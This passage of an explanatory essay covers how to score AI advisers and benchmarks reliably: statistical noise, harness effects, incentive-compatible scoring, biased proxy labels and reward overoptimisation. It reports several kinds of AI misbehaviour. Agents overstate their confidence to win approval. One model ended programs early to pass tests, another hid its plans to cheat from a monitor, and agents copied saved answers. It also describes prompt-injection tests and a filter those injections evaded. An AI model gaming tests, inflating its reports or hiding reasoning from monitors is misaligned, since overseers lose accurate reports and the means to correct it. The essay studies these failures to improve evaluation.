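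The holdout set would expose a large advantage from the developer's access to the problems, but might miss an advantage of several points. If a model solved about half of 250 problems that its developer had seen, its score on 50 unseen problems would have to differ by about 15 points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

### What 43 problems can show

According to Epoch AI, FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, has had 43 problems since a June 2026 update that also corrected errors elsewhere in the benchmark. Two are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the 41 private ones.

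If we treat the problems as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of a score is

√[p × (1 − p) / n],

where p is the share of the pool that the model can solve and n is the number of problems. For a model that can solve half of them, this is 7.6 points with 43 problems. Its score could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%, and each problem is worth 2.3 points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, which matches 42 correct answers out of 43. The formula above is too crude for a score this close to 100%, but an exact calculation gives a 95% interval from about 88% to almost 100%. So Astra can almost certainly solve most problems of this kind, but the test can't distinguish a model that fails one problem in ten from a model that fails one in a thousand.

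Scores on so few items are also a weak basis for choosing between two models. Suppose two models disagree on ten of the 43 problems, with one solving eight of those and the other solving two. The first leads by 14 percentage points, but two equally good models would split the ten at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

The company's forty launches have the same limitation. If one adviser is right about 70% of launches and another about 60%, and their errors are independent, the better adviser will score higher only about five times in six.

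### The same games with different software

Even with a secret answer key and a large test, the score depends on how the scorer runs the model. A harness is the software that presents the items to a model, stores its earlier work and carries out its actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness on the same semi-private games.

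The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models. The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
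|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

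Comparing models' scores can be misleading if the models used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize cites such differences as a reason not to compare developers' self-reported scores.

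Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, treat the model and its surrounding software as a single subject in tests of AI agents, because the software contributes substantially to performance. If the company plans to use its adviser through a particular harness for A and B, it should also run the forty launches with that harness, to learn how well the two work together.

ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness because it wants to compare models under identical conditions and believes a future system with general intelligence should succeed under them. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the harness for each. OpenAI's approach is more informative for the company's decision, provided the company can use the same settings and tests each rival adviser with the harness it would have in use.

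## Whether a fixed decision rule works when the AI gains from the decision

A withheld benchmark leaves out any stake the adviser may have in a real decision. Nobody earns anything from a high rating when the adviser forecasts forty past launches, but with a live product, the adviser's developer might collect a fee if the company launches. The arguments for always launching the best-rated product assume that the adviser cares only about its score, so they could fail when it has a stake in the launch, even if the label is action-neutral.

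*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) studies advisers who have a stake in the decision they inform. In one example, a chief strategy officer asks a division head for the probability that demand for a new product will be high, and funds development if the answer is above some threshold. The division head may gain influence if the project goes ahead, so she has a reason to overstate demand.

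Suppose our company now considers one product at a time. A success earns it $2 million and a failure costs it $3 million, so it breaks even when the chance of success is 0.6. It gives the adviser a Brier score, and the fee makes a launch worth another 0.04 points to the adviser. An adviser that believes a product has a 0.5 chance of success expects 0.75 points for reporting 0.5. If it reports 0.6 instead, its expected score falls to 0.74, but the company launches and the adviser's expected total rises to 0.78.

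### Charging the adviser for its gain

Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, which gives the expert a proper score minus whatever the decision is worth to the expert. In our example, the company subtracts 0.04 points whenever it launches. The lie then earns 0.74 in total, while the truth still earns 0.75. Boutilier proves that a scoring scheme must have this form to make honesty optimal for such an expert.

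The company only has to promise to subtract the value of whatever decision it makes. It doesn't have to reveal its threshold in advance. Keeping the threshold secret without subtracting anything would make lying less attractive, but an adviser with a good guess about the threshold would still lie.

The company could also offset what the adviser gives up by adding points for every refusal, 0.04 in this example. The adviser then gets 0.04 either way, so it has no reason to lie, but also no reason to be accurate. To reward accuracy, the company also needs to give it a strictly proper score.

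An outside expert who thinks the company will launch anyway may prefer to say nothing, because they would then earn the fee without any charge. To be sure that the expert takes part, the company may have to offer as much as the expert could gain from a different decision. That is a small amount when the stake is 0.04 points, but it could cost more than the advice is worth if the developer stands to earn millions. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who have little at stake, who want roughly what the principal wants, or who have to answer when asked. An AI that the company runs itself would probably have to answer.

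The company also has to know what the decision is worth to the adviser. Suppose the fee is worth 0.05 points and the company subtracts only 0.04. The remaining 0.01 is enough to offset the penalty for an exaggeration of up to 0.1, because the Brier score squares the error. The company will then launch products with a chance of success as low as 0.5. If it subtracts 0.01 too much, the adviser will understate the chances of products between 0.6 and 0.7 to avoid the deduction.

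These mistakes affect only products near the threshold, where the company has less to lose. A product with a 0.5 chance of success loses the company half a million dollars on average. Boutilier proves general limits on the loss and suggests a score that penalises errors more steeply near the threshold, because a small lie can change the decision only there. But small errors can still cause many wrong choices when candidates are close together, as happened in Zhou and colleagues' simulations.

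### Raising the bar

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider a principal who can't charge the adviser. Their main example is an AI agent that states its confidence in an action and asks permission to carry it out without human review. The agent has no money, and its developer fixed its rewards during training. The principal controls only which reports to approve.

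With the Brier score, the agent chooses the report that maximises

prize × (chance of approval) − (report − belief)²,

where the prize is the value of approval in score units. For our adviser the prize is 0.04, so it will exaggerate by up to 0.2 to get a launch. If the company sets the bar at its break-even point of 0.6, every product with a chance above 0.4 will pass.

The company can predict this exaggeration and raise the bar to

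0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8.

An adviser that believes 0.5 would have to overstate its belief by 0.3 to reach the new bar of 0.8. It would lose 0.09 points by doing so, which is more than the launch is worth to it, so it tells the truth and the company refuses. An adviser that believes 0.7 loses only 0.01 by reporting 0.8, so it exaggerates and gets the launch. At 0.6, the loss from exaggerating equals the value of the launch, so the adviser is indifferent to which way the decision goes, as is the company.

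| Adviser's belief | Bar at 0.6 | Bar at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | reports 0.3, refused | reports 0.3, refused |
| 0.5 | reports 0.6, launched | reports 0.5, refused |
| 0.6 | reports 0.6, launched | reports 0.6 or 0.8, either result |
| 0.7 | reports 0.7, launched | reports 0.8, launched |
| 0.9 | reports 0.9, launched | reports 0.9, launched |

With the higher bar, every decision is right, but the reports are no longer calibrated. If the adviser's beliefs are accurate and evenly spread, products it reports at exactly 0.8 succeed about 70% of the time. The company can't correct an individual report, because 0.8 could stand for any belief from 0.6 to 0.8. This is harmless if the company only wants to know whether to launch, but not if it also uses the number to decide how large a factory to build. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a triage score that a clinician reads and acts on.

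The company could keep the reports informative by approving each product with a probability equal to its report. Every adviser would overstate its belief by 0.02, and the company could subtract 0.02. But it would launch 32% of the products with a 0.3 chance and refuse 8% of those with a 0.9 chance. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that when a bar can separate good requests from bad ones, the best rule never has the approval probability rise in a straight line with the report, as it does here. Any rule that gets every decision right guarantees approval only for reports of 0.8 or more, so advisers with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.8 have to exaggerate.

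The chance of approval could rise steadily from zero at a report of 0.7 to certainty at 0.8, instead of jumping at the bar, and the decisions would be the same. With a more gradual rise, some good products would not be certain of approval, because their advisers would report less than 0.8.

If the company could deduct 0.04 points for each approval, it would get honest reports with a threshold of 0.6. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this would not improve the company's decisions, so the deduction is useful only if someone needs the probabilities themselves.

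The right bar depends on the scoring rule but not on how many good products the adviser sees. With the same break-even point and prize, the right bar under the logarithmic rule is 0.731. A company that used 0.8 with that rule would turn away good products whose chance of success is between 0.6 and about 0.68.

### When no bar is high enough

A reported probability can't go above 1, and an adviser that believes the probability is 0.6 loses an average of 0.16 points on the Brier score by reporting 1. If a launch is worth more than that to the adviser, even a rule that requires a report of 1 lets some bad products through.

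The company can reduce the adviser's expected gain by approving only some requests. If a launch is worth 0.32 points to the adviser, the company can launch half of the products that the adviser calls certain and refuse everything else. The adviser then claims certainty for every product with a chance above 0.6 and for none below it. The company launches no bad products but loses half of the good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule that rejects all the bad products does better, but they leave open whether the company would do better by letting a few through.

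If the company uses the Brier score, a deterministic rule therefore works only when the prize is below a certain size. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because its penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

### Scoring the requests that the company refuses

The formula for the raised bar subtracts the penalty for inaccuracy from every report, including those the company refuses, so it requires a label even for products that never launch. Boutilier similarly assumes that the principal eventually observes the same outcome, such as the level of demand, whatever he decides.

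Without labels for refused products, a bar of 0.8 can let through weak products or block strong ones. Suppose the company scores only launches, using a Brier score between 0 and 1, and a refusal gets zero. A launch then always gives the adviser a positive score, so it will claim at least 0.8 even for a product with a 0.1 chance. If the company instead subtracts 1 from each score, so that a perfect forecast gets zero, the adviser will prefer a refusal for any product with a chance below about 0.96.

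A company with full control over the payments could avoid both failures. It could keep the bar at 0.6, pay 0.2 minus the squared error for a launch, and pay nothing for a refusal. The adviser would then want a launch only if it believed the chance was above 0.6. But it would have no reason to be accurate about the products it expected the company to refuse.

A proxy can supply the missing labels. The company could run a trial sale of every product before asking for advice, then score the adviser's forecast of the trial whether or not the product launches. But a noisy trial weakens the penalty for exaggerating. If the trial is right two times in three, an adviser at the break-even point would honestly forecast a 0.533 chance of a good trial, and the forecast required for a launch has to be 0.733. No honest forecast can exceed 0.667, so the adviser must exaggerate to get any product launched,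 and every approved product has the same forecast. Multiplying the payments by nine would restore the original incentives.

An auditor can provide labels too, by checking refused plans as well as approved ones. To use a holdout, the company could mix past products with known results into the live requests and score the adviser on all of them. The adviser must not be able to recognise these products, or it could be honest about them and exaggerate about the rest.

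A biased label also shifts the effective cutoff. If the label averages 0.1 above the true chance of success, an adviser with a belief of 0.5 will behave as if it believed 0.6. The company will then launch products it should reject, even if it calculated the cutoff correctly for the prize.

### Paying more for accuracy

The company could try to make the fee less important by paying more for accuracy. If it multiplies the adviser's score by four, the launch is worth only 0.01 in the original units and the bar falls to 0.7. If it multiplies the score by 100, the bar falls to 0.62.

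Della Penna shows when this approach works for advisers in general. Larger payments can outweigh any fixed outside interest, provided that honesty still earns more than lying after allowing for the worst that the label's faults could do. Let c be the number by which the company multiplies its payments. Honesty is the best choice if

c × (margin − 2 × L × e) > outside interest,

where 2 × L × e is the allowance for leakage from the analysis of audits. If the bracket is zero or negative, no multiplier satisfies the condition.

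In the audit example, the adviser should have said that a plan needed work. Honesty earned 0.3 points more than lying under a thorough audit, but 0.1 points less under the quick check. Suppose the adviser also gains 0.5 points from a launch. With thorough audits, doubling the payments raises honesty's lead to 0.6, which outweighs the gain from the launch. With the quick check, doubling the payments raises the lie's lead to 0.2, and the adviser still gets the 0.5 from the launch. The company therefore has to improve its label before it increases the payments.

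The same is true of the raised bar. If the label averages 0.1 too high, larger payments reduce the exaggeration that the fee causes, but they also encourage the adviser to follow the label more closely. The company will keep launching products with a 0.5 chance however much it pays.

Della Penna adds that the outside interest must not grow with the payments. If the value of an AI vendor's contract grows as fast as the company's budget for scoring the AI, raising that budget achieves nothing.

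### What an AI could gain

A human expert might gain money or influence from the decision. Della Penna's examples for paid advisers include winning a contract, getting an easier task and favouring an affiliate. With an AI, these benefits may go to its developer. They affect the AI's reports only if its training or instructions give it a reason to pursue them.

Training can reward a model more directly for getting permission to act. If a developer rewards both accuracy and permission, Lovén and Tarkoma's prize is the weight on permission divided by the weight on accuracy. The developer can reduce the exaggeration by lowering that ratio. But the company that uses the model may not know the ratio, and the model may not have learned to optimize exactly what its training rewarded.

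If the company guesses wrong about how much the adviser gains from a launch, it will set the raised bar in the wrong place. With a bar of 0.8, an adviser that gains 0.09 points from a launch gets approval for products with a chance of success as low as 0.5. If the adviser gains only 0.01 points, products need a chance of at least 0.7.

The company could estimate the prize from past launches. Suppose beliefs are evenly spread and products reported at exactly 0.8 succeed 65% of the time. The beliefs behind those reports then probably ranged from 0.5 to 0.8, so the prize is about 0.09. But the company would need more than 300 such launches to distinguish a 65% success rate from the expected 70%.

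Boutilier proves what an adviser should do to maximise its payoff, as do Lovén and Tarkoma. Della Penna notes that such results don't establish whether a particular language model will find the best response. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, AI agents exaggerated their confidence to be selected, which is some evidence that models respond to a reward. But those agents knew about the reward from their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what a model will pursue when nobody mentions one.

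This uncertainty matters more for a raised bar than for a compensation rule. Suppose an AI that always states its true belief reports 0.7 for a product with a 0.7 chance of success. A company that has raised its bar from 0.6 to 0.8 will reject the product, while a company using a compensation rule keeps the bar at 0.6 and launches it.

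## Whether the stand-in measures what the principal wants

An adviser with no stake in the launch can still lead the company to the wrong product if the label is biased. Suppose the adviser believes A will succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. The company asks for each product's chance of success and scores the answers against trial sales with a Brier score. B is a novelty that many people buy once, so its trials go well 70% of the time, compared with 60% for A.

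The adviser scores best on average by reporting the label's average, so it reports 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, and the company launches B. Reporting its real belief about B would lower the adviser's average score by 0.04 points, and it has no reason to accept that because the company rewards it for matching the trials.

The company will make the same mistake whenever it faces this choice, losing ten successes over a hundred such decisions. If it had scored real launches instead and given B a 1% chance, it would have lost only 0.1 successes to the randomness. A proxy lets the company avoid launching the worse product at random, but can lead it to launch that product every time if the proxy is biased.

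Noise has a different effect from bias, as the table shows.

| What the company scores against | Report for A | Report for B | Launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| A trial that is right two times in three for both products | 0.53 | 0.50 | A |
| A trial that is 0.2 too high for both | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| A trial that is 0.2 too high for B only | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |

The noisy trial in the second row weakens the adviser's incentive to be accurate and brings the two reports closer, but A still ranks first because the adviser reports the average result of a trial. If the company ignored the adviser and launched whichever product did better in a single trial, tossing a coin to break ties, it would pick B about 48% of the time.

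A bias that is the same for both products doesn't change their order either, though it could lead the company to launch something when it should launch nothing. The choice changes only if the label favours the worse product by more than the real difference between the two. Suppose the real difference between A-like and B-like products is equally likely to be any value from −0.5 to 0.5. A bias of 0.2 towards B then changes one decision in five and loses two successes per hundred decisions. The changed decisions are the close ones, where the company most needs advice.

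The company could discover this bias by tracking whether its launched products succeed. Products like B would succeed only half the time after forecasts of 0.7, and the company would need about two dozen launches to be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't chance. Until then, the adviser's record against the trials would look excellent.

### Where the bias comes from

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, study tools that predict a recorded label in place of what their users care about. Examples include predicting the cost of medical care instead of medical need, re-arrest instead of reoffending, and supervisors' reviews instead of job performance. They cite cases where biased labels contributed to the unwarranted firing of teachers and unequal access to medical resources.

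They examine five problems: measurement error, unobservables, selection bias, intervention effects and confounding. Each could affect the company's trial sales or the records it uses to interpret them.

Measurement error is the gap between what is recorded and what matters, in this case between trial sales and long-term profits. An error of the same size for every product doesn't affect the ranking, but here the error is larger for B because of its novelty.

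Unobservables are facts that people use in a decision but that are missing from the model's data. A doctor may act on a heart reading taken minutes ago, while the model has only the medical record. The company's managers may have launched some past products because a retailer had privately promised a large order. An adviser that learns from those launches will overrate similar products without such a promise.

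Selection bias arises because the company knows the profits of only the products it launched. If it launched only products with good trials, it can't tell from its records how often a product with a bad trial would have succeeded. Confounding occurs when something else affects both the decision and the result. For instance, if managers gave their favourite products more advertising, those products will seem to have sold well on their own merits.

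Intervention effects are changes that the decision itself causes, and they can move the proxy and the target in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a treatment programme that raises a patient's medical costs while improving their health. A model that predicts costs would then rate the patient as needier even though their health had improved.

According to Guerdan and colleagues, fewer of these problems arise when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, which is another advantage of a trial that the company runs before it asks for advice. But the trial still has measurement error, and the company can learn how trial results relate to profits only from past launches, where all five problems may arise.

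### A perfect score on the wrong label

A system can do extremely well on a proxy and badly on the target. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, proves this for detectors, which a principal might use to find bad plans or dangerous messages. A detector gives each item a number. A common measure of its quality is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher number than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

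The proof uses an example in which a detector's scores for launch plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy label is "bad" for every plan with a score above one half. The detector's AUC on the proxy is therefore 1. The true label matches the proxy for a randomly chosen share *a* of the plans and is the opposite for the rest.

A truly bad plan is in the upper half with probability *a*, and a truly good plan with probability 1 − *a*. A random bad plan therefore gets a higher number than a random good one with probability

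a² + ½ × a(1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)a = a.

The first term covers pairs with the bad plan in the upper half and the good plan in the lower half. The other two cover pairs in the same half, where each plan is equally likely to have the higher number. If the labels agree on 70% of plans, the AUC on the true label is 0.7. If they never agree, that AUC is 0, even though the detector's AUC on the proxy is still 1. So a high AUC on the proxy does not by itself guarantee any minimum AUC on the true label.

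This is a worst case, and few principals would choose a proxy that is always wrong. The company could rule it out by checking a few dozen plans against both labels. Xiao also gives a condition under which the AUC on the proxy is close to the AUC on the target. If the probability that the detector's number falls in any given set differs by at most 0.05 between items that are bad under the proxy and items that are truly bad, and the same holds for good items, then the two AUCs differ by at most 0.1. An AUC of 0.95 on the proxy would then mean at least 0.85 on the target. But checking this condition requires items that have both labels.

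Xiao's practical case is DonkeyRail, a filter meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents by email. The filter had an AUC of 0.998 on a stored test set in which an item was labeled "malicious" exactly when it contained a particular role-playing phrase. Xiao instead gave agents emails with a hidden instruction to do a harmless sum and pass the instruction on. An agent's reply counted as spreading the instruction if the next two agents both did a new sum. The filter's AUC for telling these replies from legitimate ones was 0.53.

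DonkeyRail looks for text that resembles earlier emails, so it can wrongly flag legitimate copying. With one of the two models tested, users' requests to quote an email or reuse a template produced 30 replies that contained the full text, and the filter flagged all of them. The two AUCs come from different sets of emails, so the change of label may not explain the whole drop. The new test also used only one kind of instruction.

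### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Even when a benchmark is withheld and has real answers, those answers or the tests are often wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI programmers, gives a model the description of a real software fault and runs hidden tests on its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the 138 of its 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

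The most common flaw was tests that required details missing from the description. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails if its author chose a different name. In another, the description covers one fault but the tests check three.

OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of all 500, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. An audit of failures is also unlikely to find tests that let bad repairs through.

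Errors of this kind matter more as models improve. Suppose 16% of the problems are impossible. If a model solves half of the others, about 28% of its failures come from impossible problems. If it solves 90% of the others, that share rises to about two thirds. A developer who studies the stronger model's failures to decide what to improve will mostly be studying mistakes in the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these, and a separate review by five engineers per task confirmed 249. The auditors did not review the other 445 tasks as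 closely, so they may have missed some errors.

The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents chose it in 4.1%. A model might also pass an unfair test by guessing what it requires or remembering the official repair.

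Mathematics benchmarks have answer keys that are simpler but not always better. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had found apparent fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the final figure at 42%. Of the original 350 problems, the update corrected 135 and removed 12. The review covered every level of the benchmark, so its figure is closer to an overall error rate than either of OpenAI's.

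An answer key with many errors may still rank models correctly. If errors make 30% of the items impossible, models that can solve 90% and 80% of the others will score 63% and 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the better model still leads. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports roughly this pattern for FrontierMath, where scores rose after the correction but the rankings stayed broadly the same.

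The ranking can change if one model benefits from the errors. If the weaker model has memorised the official answers to a third of the impossible items, it scores 66% and overtakes the better model. This could happen on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a setting that the tests required but the description didn't mention. The setting apparently came from its training data.

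A flawed test set may need more than one round of corrections. SWE-bench Verified was already a corrected version of an earlier benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from that benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound.

### Safety labels that measure something else

Many safety benchmarks use another language model or a simple rule to decide whether an AI misbehaved. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) compared such labels with the answers of Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for questions such as whether a response is deceptive. A reader then examined 311 items from 21 benchmarks on which Jev and the benchmark disagreed.

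The reader found that Jev was wrong on 79 items, and attributed 89 to a faulty rule or definition and 46 to a mistaken judge or annotation. On 75 others, the label differed from a reasonable understanding of the misbehaviour. The reader left 22 unclassified.

These counts don't give the share of all safety labels that are wrong, because the reader looked only at disagreements, often the ones where Jev was most confident. Nobody checked the reader's verdicts, and 83 of the 89 faulty-rule cases came from one benchmark.

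That benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, tests whether a model obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in its input. For example, a model might have to decide whether a message is hateful, but the message ends with an instruction to say whether it is spam. The benchmark counts the attack as successful only if the model obeys and also answers the attacker's question correctly. By this rule, 211 of 300 attacks succeeded, but the model obeyed in 293. A principal who relied on the official figure would think the model resisted nearly a third of the attacks, when it resisted about one in forty.

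Another benchmark had the opposite problem. One part of SycophancyEval is meant to measure whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user, but its label records whether the answer is wrong. The model Guo and colleagues tested answered 44 of 50 questions wrongly even when the user had expressed no opinion. The official label marked 123 of 150 cases as misbehaviour, but the model's answer had moved towards the user's suggestion in only 15.

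The choice of judge can matter just as much. AbstentionBench includes questions that a model should decline to answer. One language model, acting as judge, found that the tested model had answered 97.3% of them instead of declining. Another judge, given the same instructions, put the figure at 47.3%.

Some automated labels are much better than this. On a set of 1,360 responses to harmful requests, the benchmark's usual scorer agreed with the typical verdict of five human raters 94% of the time. When Guo and colleagues corrected the two faulty definitions, Jev's median AUC across benchmarks rose only from 0.886 to 0.893, so even these serious errors had little effect on the study's overall result. A principal who wants a general impression from dozens of benchmarks can therefore tolerate a few bad ones, but a principal who relies on a single benchmark needs that one to be sound.

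Their method also makes it easy to choose which labels a person should read. The company could have a second model score the same plans and send its analyst the cases where the two models disagree most. This comparison would miss errors that the models share, and the company would have to check a separate random sample to estimate how often its labels are wrong.

### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

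A fair test can still leave out much of what the principal wants. Software maintainers, for example, want code that works, but they also want it to be readable and to fit the rest of the project. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, has directly compared passing tests with meeting maintainers' standards.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing code was ready to merge into the project. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to get it ready, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

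METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR measured that inconsistency by also showing them human-written changes that their projects had accepted, of which they approved only 68%.

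Some SWE-bench Verified tests fail correct repairs, while others pass repairs that a maintainer would send back. These errors may partly cancel in the average score, but the affected repairs are still scored wrongly. The comparison with maintainers' judgments is somewhat unfair to the models, because a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainers and a chance to revise.

### When someone optimises against the label

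A biased label does more damage when a developer trains or selects an AI to score well on it. Suppose the company has an AI write many launch plans and keeps the one that its quick check rates highest. One plan in a thousand contains wording that always gets a perfect rating, however bad the plan is. If the AI writes ten plans, there is about a 1% chance that at least one contains this wording. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Choosing from more plans gives the company better ones at first, but eventually it gives the company plans that rate highest because of this wording.

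In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured how a stand-in score diverges from the score it imitates. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, so that they can use its ratings to improve another AI. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a large reward model provided the "true" scores. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then used them to optimise a language model. The small models' ratings kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell.

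They described the true score with two formulas, one for each method of optimisation:

- choosing the best of many answers: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its ratings: d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β are fitted to the experimental results and depend on the size of the reward model. Roughly, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly that gain disappears.

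For example, take α = 1 and β = 0.25. When the company chooses the best of n answers, d² is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2, where the true score peaks at 1. Choosing the best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a true score of 0.75. The company would generate far more answers and get a lower true score, while the ratings it could see kept improving.

The true score peaked higher with larger reward models and with more training data. The smooth curves suggest that a developer could stop near the peak, but they would have to measure the true score to find it.

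More recent work deals with labels that developers use today, such as software tests and language models acting as judges. These labels often fail because a model learns a specific trick for scoring well. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned during training to end a program before all the tests had run, which the scoring system counted as a pass. Once a model has found a trick that works on most tasks, more training can make it use the trick on nearly every task.

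This can happen without any change to the AI's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the changes that raise the score. One system checked contracts for breaches of company policy. A data error had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the missing clauses, but this counted as a mistake under the wrong label, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the instructions.

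In another case, the optimiser found that the judge was more likely to accept explanations containing certain words, so it instructed the system to include them in every explanation. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more accurate at finding breaches.

These are one team's experiences, mostly on test sets of fewer than 60 cases, so they don't show how often such failures occur. But they show that a wrong answer key or a biased judge can steer an optimiser. Keeping some test cases hidden, as Wahi's team also did, protects against memorising particular cases but not against a judge that favours certain words, because the same judge scores the hidden cases.

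Wahi's team also tried to fix a judge that rated the quality of code. Four rounds of rewriting its instructions did not help. Making it write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. Most of those reference scores came from a language model adjusted to match human engineers, so the increase is only indirect evidence that the judge agrees more with people.

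### What counts as a success

How a scorer counts cheating can affect a recent model's result more than any other scoring choice. METR summarises an AI agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of counting them gave 71 hours.

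The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model, tasks and attempts are the same. The gap is so large partly because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so changing the labels on a few long tasks can greatly change the estimated task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

The right label for cheating depends on the principal's purpose. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, since the software it received wouldn't do the job. The choice is harder for someone who wants to know the most the model could do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could therefore underestimate the model, but counting them all as successes could overestimate it.

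Principals first have to notice the cheating. Wahi's team noticed it by accident, because one test case was faulty and no honest analysis would produce its official answer. Agents that had found saved copies of the answers passed all 47 cases in that set, including the faulty one. When the team removed the agents' access to files, the score fell to 68.1%. The team now includes such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score is a warning sign. These cases catch an agent that copies the answers, but not one that has learned what the judge scores highly.

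### Several labels with different errors

The company can also protect itself by using several labels that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. It could ask the adviser for three forecasts about each product: whether its trial will go well, whether an auditor will approve it, and whether a panel of shop managers will choose to stock it. It would score each forecast against the matching label and rank the products by the median of their three forecasts.

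Suppose only the trial is biased towards B, and each of the other labels matches the real chance of success on average. The adviser forecasts 0.6 three times for A, and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 for B. The median forecast is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so the company launches A. Because B's forecasts differ, the company can also see before launching anything that its labels measure different things.

Using three labels doesn't protect against a bias they all share. Novelty might impress the auditor and the shop managers as much as it impressed the trial's customers. Two language models trained on similar data may likewise give higher scores to the same style of writing.

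A label can also become unreliable once it is added to the score. Baker and colleagues had one model read the reasoning of another, which often described its plan to cheat. When they penalised the second model for revealing such plans, it learned to leave them out of its reasoning and continued to cheat. A developer that trains on two of the company's labels should therefore not use the third for training or for choosing between versions. If the first two keep improving while the third stays flat or falls, the AI has probably learned to raise its scores on those two without doing the work better.

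## Whether the stand-in stays reliable on new cases

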